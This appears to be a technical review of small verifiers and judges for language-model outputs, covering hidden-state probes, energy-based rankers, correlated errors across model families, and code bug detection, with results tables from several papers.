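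For single-token responses, training does not improve the ratio's ranking of tokens outside the training data. Each training step adjusts the output weights of only the two tokens it compares, so two unseen tokens keep their initial relative probabilities. Their scores stay tied, and the accuracy stays at 50%. A linear head can still rank them correctly if their hidden states differ in the right way.

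Razin and colleagues also observed the effect in small models. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the models to rank the agreeing replies higher. Both readouts ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the same replies, the linear head was still right every time, but the ratio was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The ratio almost always ranked the disagreeing paraphrases higher.

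They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, one of chat responses and one of mathematical solutions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
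| Mathematics | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row matters most for verifying mathematics. The two readouts were equally accurate on solutions like those in their training data, but on another benchmark the ratio was barely better than chance. The ratio did better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues have not established why. Neither readout carried over from mathematics to chat and code.

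The ratio depends on hidden states throughout the response, while the linear head uses only the final one, but giving the linear head the intermediate states did not close the gap. The ratio also subtracts the original model's log-probability, and removing that term did not close the gap either. The researchers' main conclusions about the linear head also hold for a generative readout that uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

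### Encoders and energy scores

A model that writes text processes it from left to right, so the hidden state at one token can't reflect anything that comes later. An encoder processes the whole text at once, so every hidden state can draw on every token. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder for a small verifier called EORM. EORM places a marker in front of the text, runs both through the encoder, and converts the marker's final hidden state into a single number.

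Jiang and colleagues call this number an energy, and lower is better. The term comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{Z}$$

Computing Z is impractical because it requires adding up a term for every possible text. But Z is the same for every candidate, so the verifier can pick the solution with the lowest energy without computing Z.

Training compares each correct solution with each wrong solution to the same problem. The loss for one pair is

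$$\log\left(1 + e^{E_{\text{correct}} - E_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

If the correct solution has energy 1 and the wrong one has energy 3, the loss is 0.13. If the energies are reversed, the loss is 2.13.

EORM's energy is an ordinary score with its sign reversed, and its training loss is the same one Razin and colleagues used for their reward models. EORM is therefore a discriminative verifier trained to rank solutions.

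The ranking loss differs from that of Cobbe and colleagues, whose verifier predicted a label for each solution separately. A verifier can partly succeed at predicting these labels by learning which problems are easy. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained one small verifier with each loss. In best-of-8 on GSM8K, accuracy was 85.9% with ranking and 83.9% with separate predictions. On MATH-500 the difference was only 0.3 points, well within the variation between training runs.

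Jiang and colleagues trained EORM on solutions from five open generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They drew 256 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH and labelled them by final answer. At test time, EORM chose among 256 solutions to each problem.

| Generator | GSM8K: alone | GSM8K: with EORM | MATH: alone | MATH: with EORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% | 90.7% | 28.9% | 63.7% |
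| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | 92.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from EORM. The paper's main comparison is with fine-tuned versions of the generators and leaves out a majority vote over the same 256 solutions, which might have produced much of the improvement.

On four sets of problems unlike the training data, EORM chose among 64 solutions for each problem. Its average accuracy was 2.1 points higher with Llama and 0.8 points higher with Qwen than that of the best alternative, which in both cases trained the generator further. On AIME 2024, one of the four sets, Llama's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, but this was an increase from only one correct answer to three out of 30.

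Li and Zhu report that EORM has 55 million parameters and their own reproduction has 53 million. Much of the reproduction is probably a lookup table that converts tokens into vectors. If it uses EORM's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, with 768 numbers for each, the table takes up about 39 million parameters, which leaves about 14 million for processing the text.

### Decision trees on hidden states

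EORM has to learn to interpret mathematical text from its training solutions. The generator has already processed a solution's text while writing it, and its hidden states may contain evidence of whether the solution is right. A verifier that takes those states as input can rely on the generator for most of the processing.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) introduces such a verifier, LiLaVe, built from decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one number in the input is above a threshold. LiLaVe uses boosted trees, which are trained one at a time, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

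The main generator was Llama 3.1 8B. For each solution, LiLaVe takes the hidden states at the last 16 tokens from five of the model's 32 layers, which makes 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers. The trees use each vector to estimate the probability that the solution is correct, and LiLaVe averages the 80 estimates. It was trained on about 5,000 solutions per benchmark, each labelled correct or incorrect based on its final answer.

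Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe's AUC with that of two verifiers built from Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on more than 250,000 examples. They also tested a simple score based on the probabilities that the generator gave to its last few tokens.

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | 8B verifier, Mistral's solutions | 8B verifier, DeepSeekMath's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
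| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K variants) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder version | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH-500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe did about as well as the far larger verifiers, but it had the advantage of training on solutions by the generator it was judging. The larger verifiers had trained on other generators' solutions.

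These AUCs also pool all the questions, which can inflate them. Piotrowski and colleagues found that hidden states at the very start of an answer already predicted its correctness better than chance, especially on MATH. The generator has written almost nothing by then, so the signal must come mainly from the question. This may be why LiLaVe did less well at choosing between solutions to the same question. With larger numbers of samples, up to 16, using LiLaVe for best-of-N selection did worse than a majority vote. A majority vote weighted by LiLaVe's scores did best.

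Knowing which questions are hard is more useful for deciding where to use more computation. Piotrowski and colleagues had the generator answer once and sampled more answers for a majority vote only if LiLaVe's score was low. For small budgets, this was more accurate than giving every question the same number of samples. They also tested self-correction. Asking the model to correct every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Asking only when LiLaVe's score was low raised accuracy, substantially on two of the four benchmarks.

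LiLaVe scored answers to GSM8K's 1,319 test questions in 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor, using hidden states that had already been saved. One of the 8-billion-parameter verifiers took nearly 20 minutes on a high-end GPU. But Piotrowski and colleagues note that the saving is at most about half when answer generation is included, because the generator has to run either way.

### Probes on reasoning models

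A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers in its long chain of thought before giving a final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the model's hidden states show which of these answers are correct. They used open reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

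The researchers cut each chain of thought where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Another language model extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. The researchers then trained a probe, a very small classifier, to predict whether the answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. In many cases a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, was enough.

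The probes' AUCs on mathematics were mostly above 0.8, and the best was above 0.9. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.84 on MATH, 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.76 on AIME. Its AUC on logic puzzles was 0.63, though even a probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67.

On new problems, the probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. A common measure of this is calibration error, the average difference between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct. The MATH probe's calibration error was 0.03 on MATH but 0.28 on AIME. An operator who accepted answers above a fixed probability would therefore get very different results on the two datasets.

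Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer scored high enough. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and saved 19% of the tokens, while 0.85 saved 24% but lowered accuracy to 88.2%. The model had often kept generating text after reaching an answer the probe could identify as correct.

The same kind of probe worked much worse on an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The researchers suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. How the probe reads the hidden states may matter too. LiLaVe read 80 hidden states instead of one and reached an AUC of 0.88 on MATH-500 with an ordinary Llama model.

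Li and Zhu also found a stronger signal after long reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, and measured AUC only between solutions to the same problem. On MATH-500, the AUC was 0.66 without a chain of thought and 0.88 with one, when the verifier read only the hidden states from the final answer. When the verifier also read the hidden states from the chain of thought, the AUC was only 0.67. They attribute this to the model sometimes trying a wrong idea and later dropping it, which can make hidden states from the middle of its reasoning misleading.

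### HSRM: one hidden state per step

Li and Zhu's own verifier, HSRM, reads a sequence of hidden states that follows the steps of the solution. Their main generators were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which answered without a long chain of thought.

1. The generator writes 64 solutions to each training problem, and an answer key labels them. A language model that can see the reference answer rechecks solutions that simple matching did not accept.
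2. The system divides each solution into steps at punctuation and line breaks. It keeps the generator's last-layer hidden state at the token just before each break, up to 100 per solution.
3. HSRM shortens each of these vectors to 256 numbers and passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer encoder. It averages the results and converts the average into a score.
4. Training adjusts HSRM with the same pairwise ranking loss as EORM, while the generator stays unchanged.

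HSRM has 2.1 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the generator. Li and Zhu estimate that it needs about 100,000 times less computation per solution than a 7-billion-parameter verifier that reads the text. The 2P rule gives a similar figure, because HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters and, for a 300-token solution with ten steps, processes 30 times fewer positions.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM with four generators in best-of-8 selection on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. It matched or beat their reproduction of EORM in 15 of the 16 generator-benchmark pairs. It also scored 3 to 8 points higher in all six comparisons on solutions by three Llama models.

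However, the comparison puts EORM at a disadvantage. Li and Zhu's training sets ranged from 20 problems for AIME to 500 for GSM8K, and the GSM8K set contained 32,000 solutions. The original EORM was trained on at least 1.9 million solutions to GSM8K problems alone. Its text encoder starts with no knowledge of language, so it needs far more examples than a verifier that reads a trained model's hidden states.

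On GSM8K, HSRM nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter process verifier that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues developed, but it trailed that verifier on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME. On OlympiadBench, both verifiers missed many problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was correct.

HSRM's advantage over much simpler methods is small. Li and Zhu tried several simple rules, such as choosing the shortest solution or the one to which the generator gave the highest probability. In each setting, they compared HSRM with the rule that had worked best there. HSRM scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, tied in two and scored lower in two. This comparison favours the rules, because nobody could know the best one in advance. But many of the margins are tiny. On the 350 test problems from MATH-500, a lead of 0.2 points is less than one problem. Li and Zhu do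 not list a majority vote among their baselines.

Choosing among 64 solutions instead of eight hardly helped HSRM either, raising its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.2 points.

### Changing one part at a time

Li and Zhu also varied the verifier's input while keeping the number of trained parameters roughly similar. They used GSM8K and the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, and again measured AUC only between solutions to the same problem.

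| What the verifier reads | Trained parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.6 million | 82.2% | 0.52 |
| The final hidden state | 2.1 million | 86.1% | 0.69 |
| One hidden state per step | 2.1 million | 86.3% | 0.71 |
| One per step, from four layers | 3.7 million | 86.9% | 0.72 |
| Text and hidden states from four layers | 4.8 million | 86.2% | 0.71 |

The small text verifier ranked solutions barely better than chance. A single hidden state was enough for most of the improvement, and adding the text did not help.

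How the verifier processed the hidden states mattered much less. Li and Zhu replaced the transformer encoder with a simpler network of 400,000 parameters, which processes each step separately and averages the results, ignoring the order of the steps. Across eight settings on GSM8K and MATH-500, its accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the full encoder's, and neither was consistently better. Piotrowski and colleagues compared four classifiers on the same hidden states and found that boosted trees did best, though they tuned the alternatives only lightly.

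The verifiers in the table have roughly the same number of trained parameters, but they differ in the computation and knowledge behind each verdict. The hidden states come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a huge amount of text, while the text verifier was trained from scratch. The results therefore don't show that hidden states contain information missing from the text. A better test would use a pretrained text encoder, as Weaver's small verifier does. LiLaVe's comparison comes closer to this because its 8-billion-parameter verifiers could already process mathematical text. Those verifiers performed about as well as LiLaVe.

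Razin and colleagues' comparison of readouts is better controlled because both models had the same underlying network, data and loss. All of these experiments used transformers, or small classifiers that read a transformer's hidden states. They don't show how other kinds of network, such as state-space models, diffusion models or graph networks, would perform as verifiers.

### What the small size depends on

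Verifiers like LiLaVe and HSRM can be tiny because a much larger model has already done most of the computation. This makes them practical for a developer who runs the generator and can save its hidden states, but someone who uses a commercial model through an API that returns only text can't build one.

Each verifier also works with only one generator's hidden states. A hidden state contains 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, so HSRM needs a different input layer for each model. Even models with hidden states of the same length may represent the same information differently. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to train a new verifier.

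Retraining takes little time or data, though. LiLaVe trains in about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor once the hidden states are available. With the smallest generator on GSM8K, HSRM reached 83.4% after training on 25 problems and 86.2% after 500. But the generator has to solve some of the training problems. LiLaVe had an AUC of only 0.53 on MATH-500 with Gemma 2 2B, which solved about 5% of the problems and so provided few correct solutions to learn from.

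A verifier can use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the solution. Piotrowski and colleagues ran solutions by Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, through Llama 3.1 8B and applied the LiLaVe verifier they had trained on Llama's hidden states. Its AUCs on the five benchmarks were between 0.76 and 0.94, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 for a verifier that used Phi's own hidden states. Llama's hidden states therefore also contained evidence of whether Phi's solutions were correct. But Llama had to process every solution, so this method needs most of the computation of a large verifier.

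A verifier that reads the generator's hidden states could also inherit its misconceptions. If the generator has learned a false formula, its hidden states may look the same when it uses that formula as when it uses a true one. The verifier would then have no sign of the error, while one that read the text independently might recognise it. Neither Piotrowski and colleagues nor Li and Zhu measured how often this happens.

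Such a verifier can work even when the generator is overconfident. Piotrowski and colleagues scored answers to linear equations by the probabilities of the last one to eight tokens, and wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. LiLaVe still had an AUC of 0.93 on this benchmark. Training on labelled solutions evidently enabled it to detect signs of error that the generator's confidence did not reflect.

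An energy-based transformer combines the generator and verifier in one network. The network assigns an energy to a text x together with a proposed continuation y. To generate, it starts with a random proposal and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that lowers the energy:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha\,\nabla_y E(x, y_t)$$

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. An energy-based transformer searches for an answer to which its own energy function assigns low energy. If that function assigns low energy to a wrong answer, the search may lead to it, and catching the error would take a separate verifier. EORM, by contrast, judges finished solutions from a separate generator and can reject one that the generator considered likely.

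## Whether a different model family catches more errors

A verifier that reads its generator's hidden states is about as dependent on that generator as a verifier can be. A model from a different developer, trained on different data, is at the other extreme and may not share the generator's misconceptions.

A verifier could accept more wrong answers if it shares the generator's blind spots. Suppose the generator gets 20% of problems wrong. If the verifier misses 20% of those errors, it accepts a wrong answer on 4% of all problems. If shared blind spots make it miss 60% of them, it accepts a wrong answer on 12%.

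Accuracy alone may not show which verifier catches more of the generator's errors. Both verifiers in the table give the right verdict 80% of the time, but the first errs equally often on correct and wrong answers, while the second makes most of its mistakes on problems the generator also got wrong.

| Per 100 answers, 20 of them wrong | Misses 20% of errors | Misses 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 12 |
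| Correct answers rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 94% | 86% |

### Judging itself, its relatives and other families

Lu and colleagues compared related and unrelated verifiers using 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other 21, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, had also been post-trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, common sense, and factual knowledge, plus three generated tasks: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

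All the verifiers were generative. They judged their own solutions (self-verification), solutions by other models in their family (within-family verification), and solutions by models from other families (cross-family verification).

The researchers first checked whether verifier gain predicts a real benefit. They paired each of 12 models with every model in the group, including itself, and let the generator make up to ten attempts, stopping when the verifier accepted one. The improvement in accuracy tracked verifier gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

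Verification by a model from a different family gave the largest gains, and self-verification gave the smallest. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest solvers, gained almost nothing from self-verification. The paper plots the gains without giving numbers, so their ranking is clearer than their sizes.

Better solvers were also more accurate verifiers in all three settings. But they accepted more wrong solutions when they judged their own solutions or those of related models, and slightly fewer when they judged other families, as would happen if related models missed the same errors.

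Some of this effect would appear even if it made no difference whether the verifier and generator came from the same family. A strong model that judges its own output has few errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues found that errors from strong generators are hard to detect. When the same model judges other families, many of the generators are weaker. Holding the generator fixed and changing only the verifier would be a fairer test.

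### Similar solutions, more missed errors

An additional analysis by Lu and colleagues comes close to that test. They measured the average log-probability that each verifier assigns to the tokens of a generator's solutions, then subtracted that generator's average across all verifiers. A high value means the solutions resemble that verifier's own writing more than they resemble other verifiers' writing. Because of the subtraction, the measure mainly compares verifiers of the same generator, so the generator's strength can't explain much of the result.

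Among verifiers from other families, those that assigned higher probabilities to the tokens accepted more wrong solutions. By the fitted line, a verifier that assigns each token a probability about 10% higher would accept about 4.6 percentage points more of the wrong solutions and have a gain about 1.8 points lower. Within families, the share of wrong solutions accepted also rose with token probability, but the gain hardly changed.

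The paper's main measure of similarity is how closely two models' solutions align after a separate model turns each solution into a vector. Verifiers whose solutions were more similar to the generator's by this measure again accepted more of its errors. This measure is easier to confuse with accuracy, because two strong models will often both write the correct solution.

### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

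Post-training made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at judging other families' solutions, especially Qwen3. But both families also accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-verification. The post-trained Qwen2.5 models solved 8.2% more problems than their base versions, and the Qwen3 models solved 35.4% more. As before, the self-verification result reflects two changes, because post-training improved both the generator and the verifier.

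Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a second pass because they already check their work while solving. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "reconsider" and "wait". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This could also explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older models, found that gains from self-verification grew with the computation used in pretraining.

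However, the search counts phrases even if the model didn't check anything or find a mistake. The models that use these phrases most are also the strongest solvers, so they have fewer errors left to catch. A more direct test would use one model that can solve problems with or without a chain of thought, such as Qwen3, and measure whether self-verification helps more without the chain of thought.

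In all three settings, gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT than on factual questions, where there is little to check. A verifier from another family helps on those questions mainly if it happens to have learned the fact.

### How often models make the same mistake

If models from different developers make different mistakes, a verifier from another family should err independently of the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and used a regression to estimate which factors raise that rate.

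| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

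On both leaderboards, models agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Sharing a company or architecture raises the agreement, but most of it remains when models share neither. On HELM, the models' accuracy matters much more to this agreement than whether they come from the same company.

Models from different companies are not necessarily different, either. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

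These percentages are not false positive rates, which also depend on how often the verifier errs. Suppose a verifier only solves the problem and compares answers, and it also misses half of the questions the generator missed. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared misses, as in HELM, the verifier's collusion rate, and therefore its false positive rate, is 30%. It would be 17% if wrong options were chosen at random.

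Kim and colleagues graded models using the answers of another model, the judge, as the answer key. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it shared some of their errors. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

Some questions mislead nearly every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was at least about 23% on every question and 100% on some.

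*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

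The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers without labels can recover the models' collective knowledge. This conclusion is stronger than the voting result supports. A weighted vote can do much better than an equal one, as it did in Weaver, though Weaver needed a few labels.

### Whether errors converge as models improve

The regression suggests that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

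$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A κ of zero means two models agree no more than independent models would. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of the questions if they erred independently. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. Where possible, the measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.

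Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. On both benchmarks, κ was higher among the more accurate models. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Strong models may make more similar errors because they get only the hardest questions wrong, and those questions may have one especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. When the key is wrong, every model that finds the right answer is counted as making the same mistake, and strong models find the right answer more often.

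Both analyses date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover current frontier models. The 87% agreement on Colombian law shows that models still make the same mistakes, but we can't use it to extend the trend because the questions and the measure are different. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of how often two models miss the same flawed step in a long derivation.

### Judges favour models that err as they do

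Shared mistakes matter most here if they change verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters judge free-text answers from 39 models without access to reference answers. They estimated each judge's similarity to each model by comparing the two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy, an increase of 0.1 in similarity (κ) was still associated with a score 4 to 12 points higher, depending on the judge. The effect tended to be larger for small judges.

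For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). This example exaggerates the favouritism because Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well on free-text answers, according to the paper's appendix. The statistical adjustment has the same weakness because it used multiple-choice accuracy. But Llama and Mistral judges also showed the favouritism.

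Differences between models also help when a small model's labels are used to train a larger one. In the same paper, fine-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled training data for models of 7 to 9 billion. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and reached 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the small models that had labelled their data. They improved most on tasks where the two models' initial mistakes differed most.

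### Independent judges that still miss errors

A verifier from another family can avoid the generator's blind spots and still be bad at finding errors. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from engineering problems. In a validation study, five models wrote 300 solutions, and three experts labelled every step. The researchers then tested a scoring method in which a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the steps that a program could not match to a reference solution. Three of the five generators came from the same families as the judges.

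The judges' scores showed almost no bias toward models from their own family. Removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as removing one of the other judges. But each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it was given, except those by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's errors may have been easier to catch, since Zhou and colleagues found more visible errors in weaker generators' solutions.

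In the example from the start of this section, a verifier that missed 93% of the generator's errors would accept a wrong answer on nearly 19% of problems. A model closely related to the generator would accept one on 12% of problems if it missed 60% of the errors.

Using judges from unrelated families did not help. Switching from two judges on the original panel to three outside ones (Grok 4.6, MiniMax M3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro) changed the method's score against the experts' labels from 0.379 to 0.378.

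However, this is only weak evidence that sharing a model family doesn't matter. A judge that accepts almost every incorrect step from every model can't accept many more from its own family. The results of Lu and colleagues could therefore still hold for judges that catch more errors.

In another test, Gull and colleagues inserted a misstated rule or formula into 60 otherwise correct solutions without changing any of the numbers. Four language-model judges labelled at most about a third of the altered steps as errors, even though their prompt included the reference solution.

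Nearly all the incorrect steps experts found in solutions with correct answers were calculation slips. A program can catch many of these by recomputing each displayed calculation. On solutions by other models, experts confirmed 171 of the 189 slips that the researchers' program flagged. This program is less like a language model than any verifier from another family, but it found none of the 60 misstated rules, because the numbers in them were all correct.

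### What makes two models different

Changing the model family can change the architecture, the training data and the post-training all at once. The experiments rarely separate them.

The main evidence on architecture is the 7.6-point increase in the regression by Kim and colleagues. The regression adjusts for the company, but models with the same architecture may also share training data, or one may be a fine-tuned version of the other. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that using Mamba, a state-space architecture without the attention mechanism used in transformers, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. To isolate the effect of architecture, a study would need to train two kinds of network on the same data in the same way, which none of these studies did.

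None of these studies varied only the pretraining data, either. The effect of two models coming from the same company therefore combines the effect of shared data with that of everything else the developer does the same way for all its models.

Post-training is easier to isolate, because Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models with their own base versions, which have the same architecture and pretraining. The comparison shows that post-training can change how well a model judges work from its own family and from other families, but not which part of post-training is responsible.

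The study's definition of a family complicates its main result. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so three of the four post-trained families began as Qwen models. Many cross-family pairs therefore had similar architectures and probably overlapping pretraining data. The benefit of cross-family verification in this study can't be credited to differences in architecture, and a verifier with less in common with the generator might help more.

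In self-verification, a network solves a problem and then judges its own solution, so only the prompt changes. This brought almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. However, OpenAI's code reviewer is built on the same model as the generator and still finds serious bugs, so these results don't show that a verifier needs different weights from its generator.

A developer can measure how independent a verifier is without knowing what makes it independent. Kim and colleagues recommend using problems with known answers to estimate a judge's error rates separately for each model it will grade. For a verifier, the most useful figure is the share of each generator's wrong solutions that it accepts.

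## Recognising bugs by reading code

Most of the experiments so far were about mathematics, where correct solutions usually end in the same answer. Two correct programs can look different, so a verifier can't check a program by writing its own and seeing whether the two match. A majority vote over the text doesn't work either, for the same reason. Without tests to run, a verifier has to find bugs by reading the code, as a human reviewer does.

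### What experienced programmers recognise

Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) argued in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* that expert programmers rely on two kinds of knowledge. Programming plans are stock code fragments for common jobs, such as keeping a running total. Rules of discourse are conventions for writing and combining these fragments, such as naming a variable after what it holds.

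Researchers tested this by removing a line from a program and asking programmers to fill it in, without telling them what the program was for. Suppose the gap is the comparison sign between `x` and `max`, inside a loop over a list of numbers. Anyone who knows the usual way to find a maximum will write `>`. But if the program starts `max` at a million and uses it to hold the smallest number, the right answer is `<`. Experts did much better than novices on conventional programs, but lost most of this advantage when the program broke convention. In memory experiments from the same period, experts recalled much more than novices when the program was normal, but not when its lines were scrambled.

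Experts also look for beacons, features that reveal what a piece of code does. For example, a loop that swaps two elements suggests a sort. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important parts of a program, while novices barely distinguished one part from another.

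Recognition can also mislead programmers, some of whom guess what a program does from its variable names and never check the guess against the code. A careful reviewer can instead follow the code line by line, which is slower but also works on unusual code. Tests of a model that reads code should therefore measure both how well it finds bugs in ordinary code and how much worse it does when the code looks different but behaves the same.

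### A visible bug and an invisible one

A reader can spot some bugs without knowing what the program is for. If a function begins `def resize(image, width, height)` and another part of the program calls `resize(photo, new_height, new_width)`, the names alone suggest that someone swapped two arguments.

Other bugs can't be found by reading the function alone. Suppose a function should remove duplicates from a list of customer names, and its only line is `return sorted(set(names))`. This removes the duplicates but also sorts the names alphabetically. If another part of the system relies on the names staying in order of registration, the sorting is a bug, but neither the function nor its description shows that. A larger verifier given only those two things would not help, because the information it needs is elsewhere in the system.

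Many bugs are somewhere in between. The program does something slightly different from its description, and the reader has to work out what the code computes to notice the difference.

### How models learn what bugs look like

Training a bug detector requires examples of buggy code, and an easy way to get them is to damage working code. In *DeepBugs* (2018), Pradel and Sen swapped arguments or changed operators and operands in a large collection of JavaScript, then trained small networks to distinguish the altered code from the original. The networks were right about 90% of the time on these artificial bugs. On real code, about two thirds of the warnings the researchers inspected pointed to real problems.

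Bugs are much rarer in real code than in a training set with artificial bugs added. If 1% of function calls have swapped arguments, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and faulty calls, only about 8% of its warnings will point to real bugs. To be useful, it must report only the calls it scores as most suspicious.

Random damage may also produce bugs that are too easy to find. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021), Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt introduced BugLab, which trains two models against each other. One model chooses where to insert a bug and the other tries to find it, so the first learns to insert bugs that the second misses. The resulting detector found 19 previously unknown bugs in open-source software. But the inserted bugs were small edits of a few fixed kinds. Also, a detector that is never told what the code is supposed to do can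 learn only about bugs that make code look odd.

Developers' bug fixes provide more realistic examples of code with a bug (the version before the fix) and without it (the version after). These examples are less tidy because one update often includes unrelated changes.

The rankers and verifiers below learn from outcome labels instead. Programmers or models write solutions from a task description, and a computer labels each solution by running tests on it. Faulty tests can therefore produce wrong labels. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) inspected a benchmark of 230 Java tasks and found 26 whose tests accepted a function that did nothing useful, and 20 whose tests rejected the benchmark's own reference solution. They excluded all of these tasks.

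### Small judges for Java functions

Crupi and colleagues trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters to judge whether Java functions are correct. Five small generators each wrote ten solutions to each of 722 tasks, and the judges trained on about 19,500 solutions to 504 of these tasks. A judge reads the task and one solution and outputs only one token, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong.

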